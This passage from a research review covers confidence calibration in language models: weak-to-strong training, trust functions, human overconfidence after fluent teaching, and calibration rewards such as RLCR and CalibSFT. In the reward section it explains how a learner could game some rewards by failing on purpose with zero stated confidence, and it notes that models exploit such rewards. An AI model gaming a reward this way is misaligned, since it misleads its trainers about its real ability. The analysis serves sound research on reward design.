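$$\left|\text{MCE}_{\text{student}} - \text{MCE}_{\text{supervisor}}\right| \le 2\sqrt{1 - e^{-d}}$$

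The marginal calibration error (MCE) adds up the calibration errors for all possible answers and ranges from 0 to 2. For yes-or-no questions, it is twice the ECE.

A student that gives 63% wherever its supervisor gives 70% has a $d$ of about 0.01. The theorem allows the student's MCE to differ from the supervisor's by about 0.20 in either direction, so if the supervisor has an MCE of 0.10, the student's could be anywhere from 0 to 0.30. At $d = 0.1$, the allowed difference rises to 0.62. The bound is loose, and it doesn't show whether the student will be overconfident or underconfident.

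The theorem also needs an assumption that it doesn't state. Suppose half of the right answers are "yes" and the supervisor gives both options 50% on every question, so it is perfectly calibrated. The student gives the right answer 51% every time. Their disagreement is only 0.0002, so the theorem puts the student's MCE at no more than about 0.03. But the student is right 100% of the time with 51% confidence, and its MCE is 0.98. A small disagreement does guarantee that the student's average confidence stays close to the supervisor's, within 10 percentage points at $d = 0.01$. The student's accuracy can change far more, and a large rise in accuracy is the aim of weak-to-strong training.

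Yao and colleagues also ran experiments in which models chose the more harmless of two replies. They used GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion. Larger students had higher ECE. With larger supervisors, the student's ECE fell and then rose. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between the supervisor's own calibration and its disagreement with the student. That is plausible, but each series has only four sizes, so each curve has very few points.

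Longer training had a clearer effect, moving the students' accuracy and ECE toward those of their supervisors. The smallest Pythia model, which served as a supervisor, had the lowest accuracy in its series (92.45%) but also the lowest ECE (0.049), so its students became less accurate and better calibrated as they trained. The calculation above predicts this for a student that copies the probabilities of a calibrated supervisor. The largest GPT-2 model ended up less accurate than the smallest one, which had supervised it.

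These experiments are weak evidence about current models. The students are tiny by comparison, and the task is so easy that a model with 70 million parameters gets more than 92% right, which leaves little room for a stronger student to do better. The models only score two given replies, so the experiments don't test stated confidence. The pull toward the supervisor is the result most likely to hold for current models, because Burns and colleagues saw much larger students pick up their supervisors' mistakes during training.

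### Choosing which weak labels to trust

A developer could train the student only on labels that the supervisor probably got right. Burns and colleagues found that filtering by the supervisor's own confidence helped only when the labels were very poor, with an accuracy of around 60%. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) instead train a small network, the trust function, to predict from the supervisor's last hidden state whether its answer is right. They train this network on questions with known answers, then use it to score the supervisor's answers to new questions. The student trains on the answers with the highest scores.

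The method worked especially well when the 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model supervised the 13-billion-parameter version. The supervisor averaged 43.1% on five sets of multiple-choice questions.

| What the student trained on | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.8% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% |
| Labels with the highest supervisor confidence | 75.1% |
| The same, after the supervisor saw five solved examples | 77.9% |
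| Labels with the highest trust scores | 80.9% |
| True labels | 81.2% |

The advantage of trust scores over randomly chosen labels was often smaller. When Qwen3-0.6B supervised Qwen3-14B, the student scored 87.1% with trust scores and 86.0% with randomly chosen labels. In a few pairs, filtering by the supervisor's confidence did slightly better than the trust function.

The trust scores were well calibrated on general knowledge. For Qwen3-0.6B, they had an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.92, and 98% of the selected labels were right, although the supervisor averaged only 52.6% on the test questions. The scores were less well calibrated on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.11 to 0.14. The trust function also needs some true labels for training, and it worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

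Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not test the students' calibration, and filtering could make it worse. A student whose training labels are 98% right learns to be nearly certain. It also trains on few of the questions its supervisor found hard; in chess, the trust function favored easier puzzles. The student may therefore be just as certain on hard questions, where it is wrong more often.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has the strong student predict whether it can answer each question. If it predicts that it can, it trains on its own answer, and otherwise it trains on the weak supervisor's label. This method depends on accurate predictions, because an overconfident student would train on its own mistakes.

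### A weaker model can be the better judge of confidence

A model that is less accurate than the learner may still be able to correct the learner's confidence. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a less accurate but better calibrated model to adjust the probabilities of a more accurate, miscalibrated one. The method uses no true labels and retrains neither model.

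In their example, two forecasters estimate the chance that an investment will double in value. The strong one gives 10% for half of the cases and 70% for the other half, an average of 40%. The weak one always gives 50% and is known to be calibrated, so half of the investments must double, and the strong forecaster's estimates are 10 points too low on average. The smallest correction that brings their average to 50%, measured by squared difference, raises them to 20% and 80%. If the true rates in the two groups average 50%, this lowers the Brier score by 0.01, whatever the rate in each group. The weak forecaster has no discrimination, but its estimates can be used to correct the strong forecaster's average without reducing the strong forecaster's discrimination.

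Kong and colleagues prove that improvement can be guaranteed exactly when the two models contradict each other, meaning that no pattern of outcomes could make both calibrated. The method therefore can't correct the strong forecaster's overconfidence when the models don't contradict each other. If the strong forecaster had given 20% and 80% from the start, its average would have matched the reference's, and the method would have changed nothing, even if the true rates were 40% and 60%.

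The experiments used the method on 8-billion-parameter models from three families. The strong model was the version trained to follow instructions, and the reference was the same model after pretraining alone. These are the results on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam.

| Family | Reference: accuracy, ECE | Strong model: accuracy, ECE | Strong model after correction: accuracy, ECE |
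|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 77.2%, 0.031 | 82.5%, 0.127 | 82.6%, 0.035 |
| Llama 3.1 | 65.4%, 0.021 | 70.9%, 0.253 | 70.9%, 0.134 |
| Ministral 3 | 75.7%, 0.053 | 80.3%, 0.166 | 80.5%, 0.022 |

ECE fell by more than 40% for all three families, here and on a test of common sense, and accuracy hardly changed. When Kong and colleagues replaced the reference with a dummy that gave every option the same probability, the improvement was much smaller, so the reference's actual predictions matter. For Llama, an existing method that also needs no labels did better, with an ECE of 0.045.

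The references were only about 5 points less accurate than the models they corrected, so the experiment doesn't show how well a much weaker reference would work. The guarantee depends on the reference being calibrated, or nearly so, which developers can't confirm without some true labels. The calculation may also become too large for open-ended answers.

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the pretrained model more simply for open-ended questions. The instruction-tuned model writes an answer, and the average probability that the pretrained model gives to its tokens is used as the confidence. This lowered ECE by 42.9% on average compared with the best rival methods that need no labels. For Llama on TriviaQA, ECE was 0.031, compared with 0.173 for the model's own token confidence. On SQuAD, another set of factual questions, ECE with *BaseCal* was still 0.296.

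Other evidence is less favorable. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested scores from the pretrained model on five Qwen3 models. For all five, these scores did worse than self-consistency, which is the share of a model's own sampled answers that agree.

### How this differs from learning from a stronger supervisor

Whether the supervisor is stronger or weaker than the learner, closer imitation brings the learner's probabilities nearer to the supervisor's. The form of the supervision also matters. Busbridge and colleagues found that small students became overconfident when they learned only their teacher's first choice. The same should happen to a strong student that learns to predict a weak supervisor's answers, including its mistakes, without seeing its probabilities.

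The main difference from training a small student on a strong teacher's labels is that a strong learner may know the right answer when a label is wrong. If it corrects such labels but still copies the supervisor's probabilities, it becomes underconfident, and trusting its own predictions can help. A small student that trusted its own predictions would usually reinforce its wrong guesses. Recall Rewrite, the method from Becker and colleagues, suits the strong teacher because it removes claims that may be true but that the learner doesn't know, while a weak supervisor calls for a trust function, which removes labels that are probably false, including some the learner might have recognized as false.

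Gao's prediction about needless hedging is largely untested. The weak-to-strong experiments mostly use labels, multiple-choice answers and chess moves, and they measure the strong model's accuracy or token confidence. None of them trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's hedged sentences and then measures how often it hedges on questions it can answer. We therefore don't know whether strong models copy a weak supervisor's hedging as readily as small models copied ChatGPT's authoritative tone.

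## Do people taught by experts overestimate what they have learned?

People sometimes overestimate what they have learned from an expert. The evidence is strongest for people who watch a skilled performance without trying it themselves. The evidence is mixed for ordinary lectures, and very little of it concerns the difference in ability between teacher and learner.

Psychologists usually measure a learner's confidence with a judgment of learning, which is the learner's prediction of how well they will do on a later test on the material. The overconfidence gap is the prediction minus the test score, as it is for models. But a student normally gives one prediction for the whole test, so these experiments can't show whether students know which of their answers are wrong. Students also tend to overestimate their scores whoever teaches them, so researchers can detect a teacher's influence only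 by comparing groups that were taught differently.

### One lecture, delivered well or badly

In 2013, Carpenter, Wilford, Kornell and Mullaney filmed an instructor giving the same one-minute explanation twice. In the fluent version she faced the camera and spoke smoothly without notes, while in the disfluent version she hunched over a desk, read from notes and stumbled over her words. Students rated the instructor 4.2 out of 5 on average in the fluent version and 1.5 in the disfluent one, but the two groups' scores on a memory test did not differ significantly. Students who watched the fluent version predicted they would recall about twice as much as they did, while the predictions of those who watched the disfluent version were roughly correct. In a second experiment, students could study the script after the video, and the time they spent on it did not differ significantly between the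 two versions.

The video was unusually simple, though, with only ten ideas and nothing to look at but the instructor. *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors* (Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, 2016) used a more realistic 22-minute lecture with slides and animations. Students heard but did not see the instructor, who spoke calmly and confidently in one version and paused awkwardly, said "um" a lot and sometimes trailed off in the other. *The Impact of Lecture Fluency and Technology Fluency on Students' Online Learning* (Witherby and Carpenter, 2022) used the same recordings with students who watched on their own computers. All five experiments used a 20-question multiple-choice test.

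| Experiment | Students | Time before the test | Fluent lecture: predicted, actual | Disfluent lecture: predicted, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, first | 70 | About a minute | 62%, 66% | 62%, 65% |
| 2016, second | 102 | 10 minutes | 44%, 56% | 48%, 62% |
| 2016, third | 91 | One day | 63%, 60% | 57%, 52% |
| 2022, first | 112 | About a minute | 53%, 61% | 48%, 54% |
| 2022, second | 214 | About a minute | 54%, 56% | 52%, 55% |

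The fluent lecture did not significantly raise predictions in any of the five experiments. Weighting the experiments by their number of students, fluent delivery raised both predictions and test scores by about 2 points, so on average overconfidence stayed about the same. In four of the experiments, both groups were underconfident. In the other, both were slightly overconfident, and the students who saw the disfluent lecture were more so. In the 2016 experiments, students who predicted higher scores tended to get them, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.44 for both versions of the lecture.

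The results differed when students answered a vaguer question, rating how well they had learned the material on a scale from 1 to 5. Students given the fluent lecture rated their learning higher in three of the five experiments (3.3 against 2.8, 2.7 against 2.2, and 2.8 against 2.4). Witherby and Carpenter conclude that fluent delivery can bias students' perceptions of their learning. But a rating of 3 doesn't correspond to any particular test score, so we can't tell whether it is too high. In the first of those three experiments, the students given the fluent lecture also did better on the test, so their higher rating may have been justified.

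Other experiments did find inflated confidence. In *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning* (Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018), students watched a 31-minute lecture in which the instructor either moved around and gestured or read from notes in a monotone. Those who saw the livelier version thought they had learned more but did no better on the test, whether they took it immediately or a day later.

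The studies may disagree because the instructor was more prominent in some lectures than in others. The 2013 and 2018 videos featured the instructor's delivery, while the students in the table only heard a voice and looked at complicated slides. When Carpenter and colleagues asked students what they had based their predictions on, more than half pointed strongly to the difficulty of the material, and more than half to their general ability to learn, both of which are reasonable guides. The topic, signal detection theory, is also hard enough that students may have noticed they were not following all of it.

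Only 33 of the 91 students in that experiment said they relied heavily on the instructor. Of these, the 12 who saw the fluent lecture predicted scores well above those they got, while the 21 who saw the disfluent lecture predicted theirs about right. Among all 44 students who saw the fluent lecture, those who relied more on the instructor tended to be more overconfident (rank correlation 0.34). This fits the idea that a confident manner misleads people who pay attention to it. But 12 students is a very small group, and the difference between the two groups of heavy reliers was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The researchers assigned the lectures at random, but they could not assign how much students relied on the instructor, and heavy reliance was more common after the disfluent lecture. The two groups may therefore have differed in other ways.

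### The gap in ability stayed the same

In these experiments the same instructor delivers the same content in two styles, so the gap between her knowledge and the students' stays constant. The experiments can show how a confident manner affects listeners, but not whether listeners become more overconfident when the speaker knows far more than they do.

*Effects of lecture fluency and instructor experience on students' judgments of learning* (2020) comes closest to testing this question. It reports two experiments in which students were told before a lecture that the instructor was either experienced or inexperienced. The label had no significant effect on how much students thought they had learned. Fluent delivery raised their estimates but not their test scores, and students more often said they had based their estimates on the delivery than on the instructor's experience. Fluent delivery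 may therefore affect students' estimates more than the belief that the instructor is an expert. However, the label changed only what students believed about the instructor, and a real expert might also choose different examples or skip steps.

A speaker with hardly any expertise can impress an audience too. Carpenter and colleagues recount a 1973 hoax in which Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly introduced a Hollywood actor to a group of medical educators as "Dr. Myron L. Fox", an expert on mathematics and human behavior. He spoke for an hour on game theory in medical education, which he had learned about from a five-page magazine article. As instructed, he filled the talk with funny stories, vague references and contradictory statements. More than 90% of the audience found it interesting and well organized, and nobody reported suspecting a hoax. But the questionnaire asked what they thought of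 the lecture, so it didn't measure how confident they were in what they had learned.

Some researchers doubt that laboratory results on fluency carry over to real teaching. *Instructor Fluency Correlates with Students’ Ratings of Their Learning and Their Instructor* raises several objections to experiments that vary how easy material is to perceive. Participants may have guessed what the experimenter expected or applied a general belief about what helps people learn, and some conditions may have been more extreme than any a student would meet. The researchers instead asked students in an actual course about their own instructor, and those who found the instructor more fluent also rated their learning higher. This avoids the artificial setting, but it doesn't show that fluency raised the ratings, because a student who is learning a lot will probably also find the instructor clear.

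### Students who learned more and felt they had learned less

Students in a lecture watch an expert solve a problem, while students in an active class try to solve it first. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) compared the two formats in introductory physics courses at Harvard. In the twelfth week of the semester, they randomly divided the students between two rooms. One instructor taught the first topic actively while the other lectured on it. The instructors swapped styles for the second topic, so each of the 149 students experienced both.

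Both classes used the same handouts, slides and worked solutions. In the active class, small groups attempted each problem before the instructor presented the solution, while in the lecture the instructor presented it straight away. At the end of each class, students rated how strongly they agreed with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class". They then took a 12-question test written by someone who had not seen the course materials.

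Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after the active class than after the lecture, but their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average student in the active class scored higher than about 68% of students in the lecture, but had a weaker feeling of learning than about 71% of them.

This effect is clearer than in most of the fluency experiments. The experiment shows that students tended to rank the two kinds of class in the wrong order, but it doesn't measure overconfidence, because nobody predicted a test score. The students in the lecture may have had an accurate idea of how they would do. Like the fluency experiments, it also varied the method of teaching rather than the gap in ability.

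Deslauriers and colleagues think the smoothness of the lecture is part of the explanation. Students who rated the instructor as effective, which in interviews they took to mean clear, organized and flowing, reported a feeling of learning about half a standard deviation higher. Once the analysis took this rating into account, whether the class had been active made no significant difference to that feeling. Students new to fully active classes may also have taken their struggle as a sign that they were learning badly. In interviews with 17 of them, 15 called the active classes disjointed, and 14 mentioned frustration and confusion.

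Another part of the explanation has more to do with the capability gap. Beginners lack the knowledge they would need to judge their own work, so they may rely on cues such as the smoothness of the lecture. One result supports this: how much students felt they had learned was more closely related to how well they did among those who had known more physics beforehand. The result was only moderately significant, and the students were all fairly well prepared and from one university. But it suggests that the feeling of learning becomes less reliable the further a student is from the instructor's level.

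In another physics course, an instructor spent 20 minutes near the start of the semester explaining that fluency can mislead students about how much they are learning. In a survey at the end of the semester, more than 65% of the students said they felt better about active learning than before, and 75% said the talk had helped. The survey covered only attitudes, and the results weren't compared with those from a similar course without the talk, so we don't know whether these students also became better judges of their own learning. Deslauriers and colleagues also recommend an early exam so that students can see how much they have actually learned.

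### Watching a skilled performer twenty times

In a survey of 500 people reported in *Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018), 63% said that when learning a skill, the first kind of help they looked for was watching others, and 72% thought it the most effective kind. Six experiments then tested whether watching makes people think they have acquired a skill.

In the first, 1,003 people rated their chance of succeeding on a first attempt at pulling a tablecloth from under a set of dishes, from 1 (none) to 7 (certain). People who had watched a video of the trick once gave an average rating of 3.1, and people who had watched it 20 times gave 3.9. The rating barely changed when people had extra time to read written instructions (from 3.0 to 3.1) or to think, so the increase from repeated watching didn't come simply from spending longer on the task.

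Nobody attempted the tablecloth trick, so the repeated viewing might really have helped. The next three experiments compared predictions with performance. Participants threw a dart, did the moonwalk on camera, or traced a maze on a track pad that reversed their movements. A panel of 100 people rated the moonwalks.

| Task and scale | Participants | Predicted after 1 viewing | Predicted after 20 | Actual after 1 viewing | Actual after 20 |
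|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dart throw, 0 to 100 points | 193 | 34.2 | 43.6 | 26.8 | 21.2 |
| Moonwalk, rated 1 to 10 | 100 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Maze tracing, 0 to 100% | 270 | 56.4 | 67.8 | 48.1 | 49.2 |

In all three experiments, predictions rose significantly but performance did not. The gap between prediction and performance grew from 7 points to 22 for the darts and from 8 to 19 for the maze. Moonwalkers who saw the video once slightly underestimated their performance, while those who saw it 20 times overestimated theirs by more than a point. In the dart experiment, different people made the predictions and threw the darts. In the other two, the same people did both, and the moonwalkers knew when making their predictions that strangers would judge the result.

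These experiments are much better evidence than the lectures that an expert's example can make a learner overconfident, because they measure confidence and ability on the same scale and the learner sees someone far better at the task. But Kardas and O'Brien varied how often people watched while keeping the performer's skill the same. The dart in the video hit the bull's-eye, and the player in the maze video scored 94%, so we can't tell whether 20 viewings of a mediocre player would have raised predictions just as much. Seeing only success may also make people think the task is easy, whether or not they feel they have learned how to do it.

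Kardas and O'Brien think the reason is that watching teaches people which steps to take but not how those steps feel. In their fifth experiment, extensive viewing helped people keep track of the steps. In the sixth, people watched someone juggle, and those who then held the juggling pins were less inclined to think their ability had improved.

Trying the skill is even more informative. After their moonwalk, 58% of the participants who had watched 20 times said they had done worse than they predicted, compared with 32% of those who had watched once. Many of those who had watched 20 times therefore quickly found out that they had been overconfident. Failing at the moonwalk is obvious and does little harm, but trying is a worse way to discover overconfidence when the skill is dangerous or a beginner can't recognize a bad result.

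### Experts are often poor judges of what beginners know

A teacher could prevent some overconfidence by noticing what a learner has failed to understand, but knowing a subject seems to make this harder. *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge* (2023) reports experiments in which learning something made people worse at judging whether others knew it. The researchers blame a lack of good cues about what other people know, because getting people to rely less on their own knowledge did not improve their estimates. The labelers in Schulman's account of chatbots have the same problem, since they can't see which facts a model already has.

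Expertise can also mislead teachers about which tasks are hard. In *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers* (2003), Nathan and Petrosino studied how 48 trainee teachers judged the difficulty of algebra problems. Those with more advanced training in mathematics were more likely to believe that students must master equations before they can solve problems written in words, but students' results don't follow that pattern.

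Experts also explain things differently from beginners. In *Bothered by abstraction* (Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer, 2001), experts and beginners taught novices to wire an electronic circuit. The experts' instructions contained more abstract and advanced statements and fewer concrete ones. A US National Academies publication describes a related problem with learning complex mental tasks by watching an expert. The observer can't see the expert's reasons for each step, and the expert may not be able to put them into words. A language model trained on finished solutions lacks much the same information.

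Chi, Siler and Jeong found in 2004 that student tutors overestimated how much their pupils had understood correctly and underestimated how much they had misunderstood, even though one-to-one tutoring ought to make misunderstandings easier to see. Asking "Do you understand?" doesn't help much, because pupils' answers are often misleading. Teaching experience may help somewhat, since experienced teachers seem better than student tutors at telling pupils who know little from those who know a lot.

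Unlike the lecture experiments, these results concern a real difference in knowledge. But they are about what experts believe and say, and they don't include measurements of the learners' confidence. An expert who wrongly thinks a pupil has understood may move on too soon and leave the pupil's overconfidence uncorrected. To show that the expert also caused the overconfidence, researchers would have to measure the pupil's confidence and compare it with that of a pupil whose teacher knew less.

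### Learning from a chatbot

Chatbots have broad knowledge and write fluently, so they might mislead learners the way a polished lecturer sometimes does. In 2025, Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of a language model's answers when the answers came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people judged the answers' accuracy better.

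The participants judged the model's answers, not their own ability, so this was not a judgment of learning. Someone could trust a chatbot too much and still be realistic about how well they would do without it. But a learner who accepts a wrong answer because the explanation is long may well be confident about the same mistake later.

Bastani and colleagues, also in 2025, published a field experiment that comes closer to the question. Nearly a thousand high school students practiced mathematics, some with a chatbot based on GPT-4 and some without. Those with an ordinary chat interface did 48% better on the practice problems, but 17% worse on a later exam without the chatbot, than students who had practiced without it. A second version, which safeguards steered toward hints instead of answers, raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the loss on the exam. Students who had used the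 ordinary chatbot did not report having learned less than the others, despite their worse exam results.

These students misjudged their learning, and the chatbot presumably knew much more mathematics than they did, but its confident tone may not be why they misjudged it. A student who asks for the answer and copies it down gets the practice problem right without learning how to solve it, and would do so even if the chatbot hedged every sentence. The success of the version with hints suggests that it matters a lot whether the student does the work. Neither experiment tested whether a larger capability gap between the chatbot and the user makes the user more overconfident.

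### Judging by ease and copying confident words

A student who has just heard a good lecture and a model trained on a stronger model's answers can both be overconfident about their knowledge, but this doesn't establish that the cause is the same.

Even without a teacher, people mistake how easily something comes to mind now for a sign of how well they will know it later. Carpenter and colleagues review experiments in which people expected to remember words better when the type was larger, or foreign vocabulary better when it came with pictures, although neither helped. Repeating something several times in a row can mislead people in the same way, because it makes the material feel familiar, but they remember it better in the long run if they space the repetitions out. Students who have tried both methods and done better with spacing still tend to believe that repeating in a row worked better.

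Ease is only one of the cues people use, however, and not every kind of ease affects their predictions. In their second experiment, Witherby and Carpenter made the slides harder to see for about half of the students. Those students noticed the poorer picture, but their predictions were no lower than the others' (54% against 53%).

A model trained by supervised fine-tuning doesn't need to make any such inference. Training directly raises the probability of the supervisor's words, including the ones that express confidence. The students in the lecture experiments didn't have to repeat the instructor's words. They gave a number of their own, and most based it largely on things other than the instructor. People may also pick up words like "clearly" from their teachers, but these experiments collected predictions and ratings, so they can't show whether that happens.

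The explanation for models requires a capability gap, but the explanation for people does not. Suppose the supervisor and the learner know exactly the same facts. Gao's argument implies that a model copying this supervisor's confident answers should do no worse than the supervisor, because it is right about the same questions. A person could still become overconfident after listening to a fluent speaker who knew no more than they did, since a talk can be easy to follow however little the speaker knows.

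If people judge how much they have learned by how easily an explanation flows, an expert who speaks haltingly should leave them less confident, even if the expert knows far more than they do. A model trained on this expert would learn to reproduce the hesitations, and whether this improved its calibration would depend on where the expert hesitated. If the expert hesitated at random, the model would too, and its hesitations would not help a user identify wrong answers.

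People and models also differ in how they find out that they were wrong. The moonwalkers found out after one attempt. In supervised fine-tuning, a model is trained only on the supervisor's responses and never makes its own attempt. On-policy distillation is more like the active physics class, because the student tries first and then gets the teacher's feedback. But that feedback consists of the teacher's probabilities for each word. If the student writes "I'm certain" where the teacher would have too, training will reinforce those words even when the student's answer is wrong.

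## Can later training tie the learner's confidence back to its own ability?

In reinforcement learning, unlike in supervised fine-tuning, the learner writes its own answers, a verifier checks them, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward does not bring the learner's confidence back in line with its ability, because it is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the learner states. A learner that is right 60% of the time earns 0.6 on average whether it says 60% or 100%, so the reward does not discourage a confident manner that it copied from a supervisor.

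Rewarding only correctness may even raise confidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, which uses this reward. Average confidence on AIME24 rose from about 88% to more than 98%, and the part of the expected calibration error (ECE) that comes from overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They offer a proof that a model which maximizes accuracy puts all its probability on a single response, but the proof shows only that this is one of the best solutions. A model that spreads its probability over several correct responses gets the same reward, so maximizing the reward does not require extreme confidence.

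### Paying for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a reward that also depends on the stated confidence. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts the squared error of the confidence from the ordinary reward:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. If the answer's true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

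$$p\,[1 - (1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The penalty $(q-p)^2$ is zero only when the learner's stated confidence $q$ equals its true chance of success $p$. The remaining term, $p^2$, grows with $p$, so the learner also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The table compares this reward with three others for a question that the learner has a 60% chance of answering correctly. The last column is for a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence.

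| Reward | States 60% | States 95% | Fails on purpose, states 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Squared error only | −0.24 | −0.36 | 0 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.07 | −0.63 | 0 |
| RLCR | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0 |

Training only on the squared error of the learner's stated confidence rewards honesty, but the learner can avoid any penalty by answering wrong on purpose and reporting zero confidence. Adding a reward for correctness doesn't solve this if the calibration term is a logarithmic score, because that penalty has no upper limit.

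Developers can't simply give calibration more weight either. If the squared error counts double, an honest learner's expected reward is $p - 2p(1-p)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half, so it would do better to fail on purpose on every hard question. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that RLCR's equal weighting gives the squared error the largest safe weight. It also reports that models trained on real question sets exploit unsafe rewards on some questions.

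RLCR penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally. Tan and colleagues construct other safe rewards that penalize one more than the other, and in their experiments the models' errors tended to shift accordingly. A reward harsher on overconfidence might suit a learner that has copied an overly confident manner.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model without instruction tuning, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, and they removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the facts it needed. They trained other copies on mathematics. The last column averages either six or five tests of other kinds.

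| Training data | Reward | Same kind of task: accuracy, ECE | Other tasks: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | No training | 39.7%, 0.53 | 53.3%, 0.40 |
| | Correctness only | 63.0%, 0.37 | 53.9%, 0.46 |
| | RLCR | 62.1%, 0.03 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| Mathematics | No training | 56.1%, 0.39 | 47.8%, 0.45 |
| | Correctness only | 72.9%, 0.26 | 52.5%, 0.49 |
| | RLCR | 72.7%, 0.10 | 50.9%, 0.25 |

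Training with the correctness reward lowered ECE on the trained task, but apparently only because accuracy rose. The HotpotQA model's ECE and Brier score both equal its error rate on the trained task and the others, as they would if it always stated 100% confidence. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. RLCR raised AUROC to 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other tasks.

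RLCR models also write a short analysis of their uncertainty before stating a number, and Damani and colleagues tested whether the analysis alone explained the improvement. Asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis only lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 without it. Most of the benefit therefore came from the reward, which fits the earlier evidence that adding expressions of doubt does little by itself.

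A separate classifier, trained to predict when the correctness-only model is right, did nearly as well in mathematics. Its ECE was 0.10 on the trained task and 0.27 on the others, and its AUROC on the trained task was 0.78, against 0.67 for RLCR. This approach requires running two large models, but it doesn't change the answers.

Results conflict on how much accuracy this training loses. RLCR lost less than a point on the trained tasks here, but in the self-distillation experiments by Zhang and colleagues it was several points less accurate than GRPO. Ma and colleagues also found a loss and suggest a reason. An overconfident model can lower its average confidence by giving more of the responses that it already marks as doubtful, and more of those are wrong. This is consistent with the derivation above, which shows that the best possible model is both accurate and honest, because training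 may still reduce accuracy on the way there. The method Ma and colleagues propose gives the reasoning and the confidence separate rewards, and each reward affects only its own part of the text. It matched GRPO's accuracy on five mathematics tests and was 4.3 points ahead of RLCR.

### A learner can't be rewarded for doubt it never expresses

A reward only affects responses that the learner produces. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from three models before any reinforcement learning. Fewer than 5% had a stated confidence below one half, even though many of the answers were wrong. They prove that the pressure to use a confidence value more often is proportional to how often the model already uses it.

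Suppose a learner has a 60% chance of being right but states 95% on 99 answers out of 100 and 60% on the other one. Training then pushes it toward saying 60% about 25 times more weakly than if it used the two numbers equally often. This could seriously hinder a learner that has copied a supervisor who is nearly always sure.

Wang and colleagues saw the problem when they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with RLCR. The model's accuracy was 39.1 points lower on MinervaMath, a set of harder problems, than on MATH500, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower. On NQOpen, a set of factual questions people typed into Google, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 52.4 points.

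Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning:

1. The learner answers each training question 50 times, and a verifier marks the answers.
2. Each answer gets a confidence target halfway between the learner's success rate on that question and the answer's own correctness (1 or 0). If 30 of 50 answers are right, the target is 0.80 for the right ones and 0.30 for the wrong ones, and the average is still 0.60.
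3. Because 61% of these targets are exactly 0 or 1, the developers draw an equal number of examples for each target value.
4. The learner trains on the reasoning and confidence of right answers, but only on the confidence of wrong ones, so it doesn't learn to repeat its mistakes.

The table averages eight mathematics tests and eight others.

| Training | Mathematics: accuracy, ECE, AUROC | Other tasks: accuracy, ECE, AUROC |
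|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3%, 0.344, 0.719 | 45.4%, 0.469, 0.657 |
| Correctness only | 64.2%, 0.315, 0.732 | 43.9%, 0.515, 0.642 |
| CalibSFT | 58.5%, 0.142, 0.799 | 46.4%, 0.255, 0.612 |
| RLCR | 65.3%, 0.145, 0.824 | 44.0%, 0.312, 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2%, 0.086, 0.863 | 45.7%, 0.182, 0.713 |

Combining CalibSFT with RLCR gave the best ECE and AUROC in both groups without reducing accuracy. CalibSFT alone overcorrected on easy problems. On GSM8K, it raised ECE from 0.034 to 0.306. The model was right 94.6% of the time there, so this error must be mostly underconfidence. RLCR then lowered ECE to 0.028. CalibSFT alone also worsened discrimination on unfamiliar tasks. The combination still had an ECE of 0.309 on NQOpen.

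The improvement matters to a user who wants the model to answer only when it is reliable. Wang and colleagues set confidence thresholds that guarantee, with 95% probability, an error rate of at most 10% on mathematics. With these thresholds, the RLCR model could answer 31% of the questions, and the version with CalibSFT 63%.

The fine-tuning took 9 GPU-hours, but sampling 50 answers per question took another 147, more than the 127 that RLCR took. Wang and colleagues describe the extra computation as small, which is true only of the fine-tuning. Sampling ten answers per question would take about 32 GPU-hours, and developers can reuse the samples.

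### Confidence before and after the reasoning

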